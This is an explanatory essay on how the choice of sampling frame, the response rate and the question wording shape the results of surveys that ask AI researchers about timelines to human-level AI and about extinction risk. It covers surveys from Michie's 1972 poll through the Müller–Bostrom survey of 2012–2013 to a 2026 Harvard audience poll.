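# Surveying AI Experts About Risk: How the Choice of Conference, Association or Field Shapes the Results

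## Who counts as an AI expert, and how a sampling frame shapes the answer

In surveys of AI experts, researchers ask people who work on artificial intelligence how the technology will develop and what harm it could do. Journalists and policymakers often cite the results as the view of the field, but they differ widely between surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) polled authors at six leading AI publication venues in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) polled a broader set of authors in 2024, and only 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as their greatest worry.

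Both findings can be true, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation. Some of the gap therefore comes from differences in the questions. Some may also come from differences in who answered, because the two teams invited people from different lists and got different response rates.

### Lists in place of a register

Unlike doctors and lawyers, AI researchers don't have to register before they can practise, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that they found no ready-made list to sample from. Anyone who wants to survey the field has to pick a substitute, and survey methodologists have terms for the problems this can cause.

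The *target population* is the set of people whose opinion the researchers want to describe, for instance everyone who does AI research. The *sampling frame* is the list of people they invite from, for instance everyone with a paper at one conference in one year. *Coverage error* is the distortion that arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population or includes people outside it. A list of authors, for example, leaves out an engineer who builds models at a company and never publishes. People who are not experts can also be included. According to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, although Stein-Perlman was not one.

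*Non-response bias* arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who were invited but did not answer. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey by Grace and colleagues, concedes in its methodology FAQ that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely than others to take part, but argues that they are too few to matter much.

*Self-selection into a field* is the tendency of people to join a field or attend a meeting because they already hold certain beliefs. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has more reason than most to attend a talk about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of one such audience, at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer for the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI authors who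 answered a very similar question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the organisers also added a qualifier to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked it more than two years later.

Reminders and payments can reduce non-response, but they don't correct self-selection. Even if everyone in that Harvard hall had answered, the results would have described only the people who were there.

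### What each kind of list includes and omits

Most surveys of AI experts use one of six kinds of list, or a mixture.

| Basis of the list | Whom it tends to reach | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at a meeting | People who care about the meeting's theme and could get there | Researchers who find the theme uninteresting or misguided |
| Membership of an association | Established researchers, often academics, sometimes from one country | Company staff and newcomers with little reason to join |
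| Authorship | Anyone who published in the chosen venues and years, including students | People who do not publish, or who publish elsewhere or in another language |
| Citation rank | Senior people with long careers in older subfields | Junior researchers and fast-growing new subfields |
| Employer | Staff of the organisations that the surveyors thought of | Independent researchers and everyone at other organisations |
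| Nomination | People whom the organisers or earlier participants know | People outside those networks |

The character of a meeting or association can matter more than its size. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the same questions to several groups of people who could be called AI experts. One group came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and Müller and Bostrom describe its members as theory-minded, mostly not engaged in technical work, and often critical of large claims for easy progress. Another came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level ability. A third group, members of a Greek professional association, had all published research in AI.

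Choosing experts by authorship still involves several decisions, although it looks more neutral. Grace and colleagues took authors from five peer-reviewed conferences and one peer-reviewed journal. O'Donovan and colleagues used arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without peer review, because people in companies and the public sector use it too. The arXiv categories also brought in scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Even so, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The team offered the questionnaire only in English.

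Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the people at leading AI companies about scenarios in which AI research automates itself and progress becomes explosive. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of that difference, but they suggest that a sample made up mainly of academics will understate how seriously people at the companies take such scenarios.

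Surveys of AI safety researchers, who are few and work at a small number of organisations, often use employer lists. AI Impacts describes one survey that went to about 117 people, mostly through a representative at each organisation, and drew 44 answers. Another went to 135 people and drew 75, a response rate of 56%. Surveys of authors rarely come close to that rate. But these lists cover people whose job is to reduce risks from AI, so the sample is limited to that group even when the response rate is high.

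Nomination gives organisers the most freedom. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers over several rounds and can revise its judgements. Its 272 participants came from the organisers' own database, colleagues' nominations, professional networks, and a public form where people could nominate themselves. The organisers defined experts by their knowledge of, or work on, the harms of AI, and screened for at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions. This panel is sensible for ranking risks but would poorly represent AI researchers in general, many of whom have never worked on harms. The study also has no ordinary response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the public form. The 79% who completed all three rounds are a share of those who had already agreed to take part.

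### How to count a response rate

A response rate is the share of invited people who answered, and surveyors can count both halves of that fraction in several ways. The usual reference is AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), the handbook of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Let I stand for complete questionnaires, P for partial ones, N for people who were eligible but gave no usable answer, and U for people whose eligibility the surveyors could not establish. The lowest and highest of AAPOR's six rates are then:

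RR1 = I / (I + P + N + U)

RR6 = (I + P) / (I + P + N)

RR2 adds partial questionnaires to the numerator of RR1. RR3 and RR4 include only an estimated fraction of U in the denominator, and RR5 and RR6 leave U out. Of these four, only RR4 and RR6 count partial questionnaires in the numerator. AAPOR accepts RR5 and RR6 only when there are no unknown cases or when it is valid to assume that none of them is eligible. It also asks researchers to name the rate they used, because a percentage alone could be any of the six.

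The choice of which respondents to count can change a published response rate a good deal. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 completed it, and 4,260 were included in the final analysis. The team cites RR6 and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started. Counting only completed questionnaires would give 5.3%, and counting only those analysed would give 4.3%. AI Impacts presumably used the last count when it put the survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. The difference is smaller in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of 582 AI researchers with a response rate of 6.2%. That rate includes everyone who answered at least the first question. About 86% of them reached the end, so counting only those people gives just over 5%.

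### Two formulas for non-response

For an average, such as the mean probability that respondents give to extinction, the error from non-response is:

bias = (1 − r) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

Here r is the response rate. The mean for everyone invited is r times the respondents' mean plus (1 − r) times the non-respondents' mean. Subtracting this from the respondents' mean gives the formula.

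In a hypothetical survey, 150 of 1,000 invited researchers respond, so the response rate, r, is 0.15. The respondents give extinction a mean probability of 12%, and the other 850 would have given a mean of 8%. The true mean for the whole list is therefore 8.6%, and the bias is 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points. If the two groups had the same mean, the bias would be zero at any response rate.

Many results are shares instead, such as the percentage of researchers who hold some view. If people with the view answer k times as often as others, and make up a share s of the respondents, then:

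true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Suppose 40% of respondents call AI an extinction risk, and people with that view are twice as likely as others to fill in the questionnaire. The true share among those invited is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 2 × 0.6), or 25%. For example, if 250 of 1,000 invited people hold the view and 50 of them reply, while 75 of the other 750 reply, then 50 of the 125 respondents, or 40%, hold it.

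k is usually unknown, so the formula is most useful for working out how large k would have to be to explain a result. For a true share of 10% to be reported as 40%, people with the view would have to respond at six times the rate of everyone else. That may be plausible for an open web poll that activists pass around, but it is much harder to believe of a survey that sends a neutral invitation to named individuals.

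### Why a low rate does not prove bias

Readers can't infer bias from the response rate alone. *Against All Odds*, an article on the robustness of survey samples, states that non-response adds no bias if the covariance between people's answers and their probability of responding is zero, meaning that willingness to answer is unrelated to what people would say.

Evidence from general surveys suggests that a low response rate does not necessarily bias the results. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between non-response rates and bias. It also describes two versions of a Pew survey, with response rates of 25% and 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points in the other seven. AI surveys often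 have response rates well below 25%, though, so these findings offer only indirect reassurance about them.

The Council also gives the example of surveys that overstate how common volunteering is because people who volunteer answer surveys more readily than people who do not. The difference persists within demographic groups, so adjusting for age or sex cannot remove it. Interest in AI risk could have the same effect. A sample could match the field in gender, country and seniority and still contain too many people who care about the subject.

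The arithmetic also gives less reason to argue over whose response rate is higher. The multiplier (1 − r) is 0.85 at a 15% response rate and 0.96 at 4%, so for the same difference between respondents and non-respondents, the survey with the lower rate has only about 13% more bias. The size of that difference matters far more, and a badly worded invitation can increase it.

Surveyors can take steps to limit and measure nonresponse bias. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked up demographic details of people who had not responded, and found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at about 84%. Such checks can identify underrepresented groups, but they don't measure the opinions of people who didn't respond.

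### HLMI and the usual risk questions

Many surveys ask when "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, will arrive. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Other surveys have used a weaker definition, such as machines doing most human work instead of all of it, so HLMI dates from two surveys are comparable only if the definitions match.

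Questions about risk come in a few standard forms. In one, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues used three versions of this question, one general, one restricted to humans losing control of AI systems, and one limited to the next 100 years. The wording covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the reported probability refers to each. Surveys that don't use probabilities ask how much concern a scenario deserves, or what worries people most. O'Donovan and colleagues prefer the second, open-ended question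 because they think asking for a forecast hides the uncertainty and variety in researchers' views.

Answers to probability questions are usually very uneven, so it matters whether a report gives the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of respondents. If nine researchers say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%. On the general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a headline using either figure would be accurate.

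The median also moves less easily. AI Impacts considered a worst case in which the least worried people had quit its survey early or skipped a question, and found that the corrected median would still be 5%. This stability limits the influence of a few extreme respondents, but it also means the median can stay the same while the answers above and below it change.

### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question, and it is easy to mistake for a difference between groups of people. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it would be by certain dates. The 50% point was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. Because the team assigned the wordings at random within one pool of authors,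 the difference cannot come from who answered.

An even larger gap appeared when the same survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. The framing may have affected the answers, as may the questions about particular jobs that came before the occupation question, or respondents may see a real distinction between the two events.

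Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that differing definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement over timelines. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. When two surveys differ in both their sampling lists and their question wording, as most do, a gap of 15 or 20 years between their results is therefore weak evidence that the two groups of experts disagree.

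## Polls of people attending AI meetings

An inexpensive way to survey AI experts is to hand out questionnaires at meetings they attend. Researchers did this at several meetings between 2006 and 2011, and the resulting estimates of when machines will match human intelligence differ by decades. Part of the difference arose because the questions changed between meetings. A larger survey in 2018 gives better evidence about the effect of the meeting itself, because respondents from three conferences answered almost the same questionnaire.

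### Michie's poll of 1972

The oldest known survey about human-level AI, reported by Michie (1973) in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field and were not selected by meeting. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, read five points off Michie's graph: 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

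On that reading the median answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median was shorter in almost all later surveys, usually 30 to 40 years. Michie's respondents don't fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism, although the coarse options may have turned some estimates of 35 years into 50. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

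Michie wrote almost nothing about how the 67 respondents came to take part, and AI Impacts could not establish in *Michie Survey* whether he had run the poll. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, later traced the questionnaire to a ten-person meeting on Lake Como in June 1972. Michie organised the meeting and gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last. He later distributed the same questions to the larger group. The Lake Como guests were mostly colleagues from a few elite institutions, and the only one without a background in the field was a bank director. The 67 may have come from similar circles, but they did not have to be interested enough in the social effects of AI to travel to Italy to discuss them.

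### AI@50, AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence

People at three AI meetings between 2006 and 2011 answered questions about human-level AI. Dartmouth College hosted the first, AI@50, in 2006, fifty years after the workshop there that gave the field its name. The second, the AGI-09 conference in Washington in 2009, brought together people trying to build artificial general intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, ran the third in January 2011, its Winter Intelligence conference on the future of machine intelligence.

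| Meeting | Answers | What respondents had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Machines that can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% "more than 50 years", 41% "never" |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Machines that pass a third-grade school test, pass a Turing test, or do Nobel-quality science | Median dates for a 50% chance: 2030, 2040 and 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | Machines that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | Median date for a 50% chance: 2050 |

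The AI@50 audience included every living participant of the 1956 workshop, many other prominent researchers, some graduate students and a few theoreticians. Over three days, they used wireless handsets to answer 39 multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the results, but they passed them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed the results for three of the questions. On the question in the table, 23 of the 123 voters (19%) chose a period within the next 50 years.

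That question set a very high bar, because someone who expected machines to do all human work might still have doubted that they would simulate "every other aspect" of human intelligence. The other two questions asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations, and its architecture, well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. For basic operations, 49% of 89 voters answered within 50 years and 21% never. For architecture, 46% of 110 voters answered within 50 years and 14% never. The share of "never" therefore ranged from 14% to 41% in one room on one day. Different people may have voted each time, but much of the pessimism in the best-known AI@50 result probably comes from the question's wording.

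The AGI-09 poll used easier milestones. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) asked 21 attendees for a best guess of when AI would reach each one, and for estimates at a range of confidence levels. One milestone was passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation. The surveyors told people who asked about it to imagine an hour-long test, because a chatbot might get through a five-minute one with tricks. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* accepts that the attendees were experts but adds that they were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing, because the conference was for people working directly towards general AI.

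In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote that their results agreed "in broad terms" with those from AI@50, which they described as a poll of handpicked academics who mostly did not work on general AI. They took both polls as signs that many informed people expect human-level AI around the middle of the century. The claimed agreement is hard to accept because 82% of the AI@50 voters had put human-level AI after 2056 or ruled it out.

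The Winter Intelligence poll used a stricter definition and had a more varied audience than the AGI-09 poll. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 35 paper forms were collected, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in fields such as neuroscience, literature and business. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Only two people implied that it was impossible. Answers about its consequences peaked at extremely good and extremely bad, and many respondents gave substantial probability to both rather than splitting into two opposing camps.

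Some of the same people attended AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence, and the ten-year gap between the two polls' medians, 2040 and 2050, means little. For a random sample of 21, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the sixth-earliest answer to the sixteenth, and in groups this varied those two answers can be decades apart. The gap between these two polls and AI@50 is too large for sampling error to explain. Some of it must be due to the questions, but who attended probably mattered too. AI@50 honoured the history of the whole field, while the other two meetings appealed to people who already took general AI seriously.

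Sandberg and Bostrom described their poll as an informal survey of "an already self-selected group" and warned that some attendees had come in groups and presumably shared views. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), suggested in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". Agreement between such polls therefore only weakly confirms their results, because the same sort of person may have answered each time.

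### The Global Catastrophic Risks conference of 2008

A meeting can also attract unusually many people who are concerned about disasters in general. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, where most attendees specialised in dangers other than AI, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked attendees to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100, but they do not state how many people replied.

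The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19%. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology had the highest medians for a single cause, at 5% each, followed by all wars (4%), an engineered pandemic (2%) and nuclear war (1%). The median chance of at least a billion deaths was 5% for AI, the same as for extinction, and 10% for nuclear war, ten times its extinction figure. The respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would probably leave no survivors, although medians from different questions don't always reflect what any one person believed.

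Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some of the blanks meant zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when someone lists the ways it could happen.

People who travel to a conference on catastrophes presumably worry about them more than most, so their 19% is weak evidence of what experts at large think. Their 5% median for AI is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because AI authors, who were not selected for attending such a conference, gave the same median in 2023 for a broader outcome that included disempowerment. The match is partly luck, since the surveys were 15 years apart and worded their questions differently. Still, a self-selected audience does not always give extreme answers, especially on a subject that most attendees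 did not come to discuss.

### The 2018 survey at three conferences

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, compared mainstream researchers with people interested in human-level AI. In July 2018 they approached attendees at random at ICML and IJCAI, two large machine learning and AI conferences held back to back in Stockholm. In August they did the same in Prague at a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI), which combined the annual AGI conference with meetings on brain-inspired systems and neural-symbolic learning. They emailed a survey link and up to two reminders to anyone who agreed to take part.

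The team collected 406 email addresses, 286 in Stockholm and 120 in Prague, and 164 people finished the survey, an overall completion rate of 40.4%. The paper gives rates of 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague, but its counts of 119 and 45 finished surveys work out at 41.6% and 37.5%. All of these rates leave out people who refused when approached, so they are higher than a response rate based on everyone approached would be. The team removed seven of the 164 from its main analysis because they worked in jobs such as sales, human resources and journalism. Including them was a small coverage error that the team could correct, and it happened because not everyone who attends an AI conference is an AI expert.

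The questionnaire avoided the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI", which might have put off one group or encouraged the other. It asked about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of them in 2018 and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents then estimated how many years it would take for each of five scenarios to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In three of these, a collection of narrow systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. In the other two, a single broadly capable system could do 90% or 99% of them.

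To isolate the effect of the conference, the team used a regression that controlled for each person's job, region and gender. The regression used the logarithms of the forecasts, so a coefficient β for HLAI attendance means that these attendees' forecasts were e^β times as long as those of otherwise similar people in Stockholm. This assumes natural logarithms, the default in R, which the team used. For a broadly capable system that can do 90% of tasks, β was −0.687, and e^−0.687 is about 0.50, so the HLAI attendees expected it in about half as many years. The table gives the same conversion for each scenario. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conferences did not really differ.

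| Scenario | Median years to a 50% chance, all respondents | HLAI forecasts as a share of Stockholm forecasts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 | 69% | 0.061 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 | 51% | 0.002 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 32.5 | 50% | below 0.001 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 50 | 54% | 0.002 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 50 | 46% | below 0.001 |

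According to the abstract, the conference had a statistically significant effect on all forecasts, but the p-value for the nearest scenario is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the more careful journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), Gruetzemacher and co-authors report that people at the different conferences had similar expectations for the coming decade, and that HLAI attendees gave significantly shorter forecasts for the more extreme scenarios.

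The team also found that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because fewer years separated their 10% and 90% dates. This largely follows from their dates being earlier. Halving the number of years until each date in a forecast also halves the range between the dates. For the two scenarios with a single broad system, the HLAI attendees' ranges were 49% and 47% as long as the others', close to the 50% that halving would produce. Relative to how far ahead they were forecasting, HLAI attendees may have been no surer than the others.

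Poor forecasting skill does not seem to explain the gap either. The questionnaire included four near-term predictions, such as one about self-driving cars, and 41 of the 157 experts gave at least one of them a probability of 0% or 100%, which is rarely sensible. When the team accounted for this overconfidence, the HLAI forecasts were still about half as long in the four more demanding scenarios.

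Almost all the questions were the same, so wording cannot explain a twofold difference, though it might explain the differences among the polls of 2006 to 2011. The 2018 survey is therefore much better evidence that the choice of meeting changes the result. But conference, job, region and gender together accounted for only about 6% to 16% of the variation in the 50% forecasts, so people at the same conference still disagreed widely.

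### Optimism or expertise

The 2018 results don't show why the two communities differ. People who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to join a field devoted to it, or people in that field may know something that others don't. AI Impacts examined this question using published predictions instead of a poll, drawn from a collection compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It noted the earliest year by which each person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

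In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The gap between the two groups of researchers was about five years among the most optimistic people and at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

These numbers come from very few people. The collection held 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by others, spread over at least 12 years. These people had also chosen to make a prediction in public, and Grace observes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

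AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups' forecasts to estimate the maximum effect of self-selection. Forecasts depend partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as temperament. If optimists are more likely to enter AI, and the most optimistic of them go on to AGI, both groups' forecasts will be too early. AI Impacts argues that this bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' forecasts, which is roughly two decades for AGI researchers and other AI researchers. It attributes most of the bias to the AGI researchers because they are a small group selected from a much larger one.

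The argument depends on an assumption about expertise. Suppose that G is the number of years by which AGI researchers' forecasts come before those of other AI researchers, S is the part due to self-selection, and E is the part due to what AGI researchers know. Leaving other causes aside:

G = S + E

The medians differ by 18 years. If expertise has no effect, or makes people expect AI sooner, self-selection accounts for at most 18 years of that gap, and for none of it if expertise accounts for all 18. But working on general AI might also teach people how hard it is. If that knowledge alone would make their forecasts ten years later, self-selection must make them 28 years earlier to produce the same gap, which is well above the supposed limit. AI Impacts concedes that expertise "could go either way", so the limit is a reasonable guess at best.

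Polls at meetings can partly test whether technical knowledge determines people's views. If it does, AI researchers and philosophers at the same meeting should disagree. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between fields at the Winter Intelligence conference, which suggests that whatever brought people there mattered more than their training. However, the groups were so small that the test could have missed a large difference, and the list of answers that did not differ significantly omits the dates for human-level AI.

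Later events can also help separate bias from knowledge. The AGI-09 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a third-grade test by 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that by 2025 AI systems could win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. The respondents, a group selected for optimism, were therefore too cautious about the third-grade test. This is only one of their milestones and does not prove that AGI researchers had special insight, but it shows that an enthusiast's early forecast is not necessarily biased.

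### The Harvard audience of 2026

The Harvard study is a recent and extreme case of selection by attendance. About 180 people came to a talk in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and the president of MIRI, gave the talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion, and the two then wrote up the survey. Their main analysis covers the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, only eight of whom were faculty members or academic researchers.

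Before the event, these 89 people's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI authors surveyed in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to self-selection, other differences between the two populations, the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, the use of ranges, and progress in AI since 2023.

The ranges can't explain much of the gap. Of the 89, 57% chose a range that started at 40% or higher. If each of them had meant the bottom of that range and everyone else had meant zero, the mean would still be about 23%, above the authors' 16.2%. The effect of the added assumption is harder to judge, because nobody asked the same audience the question without it.

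Another question avoids both problems. It asked whether respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as two earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference. Opinion may also have shifted, but that alone is unlikely to account for a rise from 40% to 93% in two years.

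Prior knowledge seems to have mattered less. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people had already heard about the arguments and how high they rated the risk on arrival. Newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates, which is consistent with the title having attracted people who were already worried.

The talk raised the mean answer to 56.9% and moved the median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answers and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. A poll at a meeting can therefore reflect persuasion as well as who attends, depending on when people fill it in. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously.

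### Strengths and weaknesses of attendance polls

The main practical advantage of polling a meeting is a higher response rate. At Harvard, 129 of about 180 attendees (72%) filled in the first questionnaire. The rate at Winter Intelligence was 41%, still far above the 15% and 4% in the two large surveys of AI authors. Polling a meeting also costs little, because paper forms are enough and nobody has to search for thousands of email addresses.

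Attendees who care about a subject are also willing to answer harder questions. At AGI-09, 18 of the 21 respondents answered individually tailored follow-up questions by email, and many gave their reasons. Several thought that $100 billion a year in funding would slow progress towards general AI, because researchers would focus on money and administration. Few authors who receive an unsolicited survey would explain their answers at such length. Meetings are also a good way to reach a small community, such as AGI researchers in 2009, who would make up very little of a random sample of everyone in AI.

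Attendees may not be typical of AI researchers, even when most of them respond. The samples are also usually small, and colleagues who attend together may give similar answers, which further reduces the information in the sample. If people come in groups of m and answers within a group have correlation ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if the 35 Winter Intelligence respondents had come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, their answers would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

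Organisers often run the poll themselves, as they did at Winter Intelligence and at Harvard, and attendees may know what the organisers think. The AGI-09 survey was also not anonymous. Repeating a poll every year does not reliably show how opinions change, because the audience changes too.

How much a poll's sample is skewed towards people interested in its questions depends on the meeting. ICML and IJCAI attract researchers from across machine learning and AI, whatever they think about human-level systems, so approaching attendees at random can give a fair picture of people who attend large technical conferences. A meeting about general AI or extinction, or a summit of AI safety leaders, attracts people who are already interested in the question. A poll at such a meeting is most useful when other groups answer the same questions, as in the 2018 survey and in Müller and Bostrom's earlier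 one, which included two specialised conferences.

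## The 2012–2013 survey of two conferences, a Greek association and the most cited authors

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent the same short questionnaire to four groups of AI experts. The survey is best known for its pooled results. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and on average respondents gave a 31% chance to outcomes that were bad or extremely bad for humanity. But the groups disagreed considerably about the risk, and people from the AGI conferences made up a much larger share of respondents than of those invited.

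### The four groups

The first group came from PT-AI, a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the conference's speakers seem to have been a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others, such as cognitive scientists. The survey invitations went out in November 2012, more than a year after the conference, and 43 of the 88 people invited responded. About 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and a number of them did not respond.

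The second group had attended at least one of two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012. AGI-12 was for people working on artificial general intelligence, and AGI Impacts was about the risks and effects of such systems. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organised the second. They announced the poll at the meeting and ran it about ten days later. Of the 111 attendees, 72 answered.

The third group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), a professional body that accepts only published AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get the members' individual addresses, so in April 2013 they wrote to the association's mailing list. Only 26 of about 250 members replied.

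The last group, TOP100, consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft Academic Search, a database of publications. The surveyors searched the web for their email addresses. The ranking counted citations from all years, so these authors were senior and older than the average academic. Many were based in the United States. Of the 100, 29 answered.

Everyone outside the Greek association received an email with a personal link and up to two reminders. The emails carried both organisers' names. People in the two conference groups had attended meetings that Müller or Bostrom had organised, so they knew who was asking. The organisers assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them, and thought this affected the response rates, which were 49% and 65% for the conferences, 10% for the association and 29% for the most cited authors.

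### The questions

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine intelligence able to work in most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". This is an easier target than the later AI Impacts definition, which covers every task. They avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because respondents might associate the questionnaire with a particular community.

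The first question asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would require before they estimated when it would arrive. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. Finally, they divided 100% among the usual five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". For the last two questions, they had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point.

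### Results by group

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of about 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

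The groups differed least on dates. Their four medians for a 10% chance all fell between 2020 and 2024. For a 50% chance, the AGI attendees' median was eight to ten years earlier than the others, but their mean was 2073, against 2072 for TOP100. Means are a poor guide here because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, but a gap that appears in the medians and disappears in the means is still not very robust.

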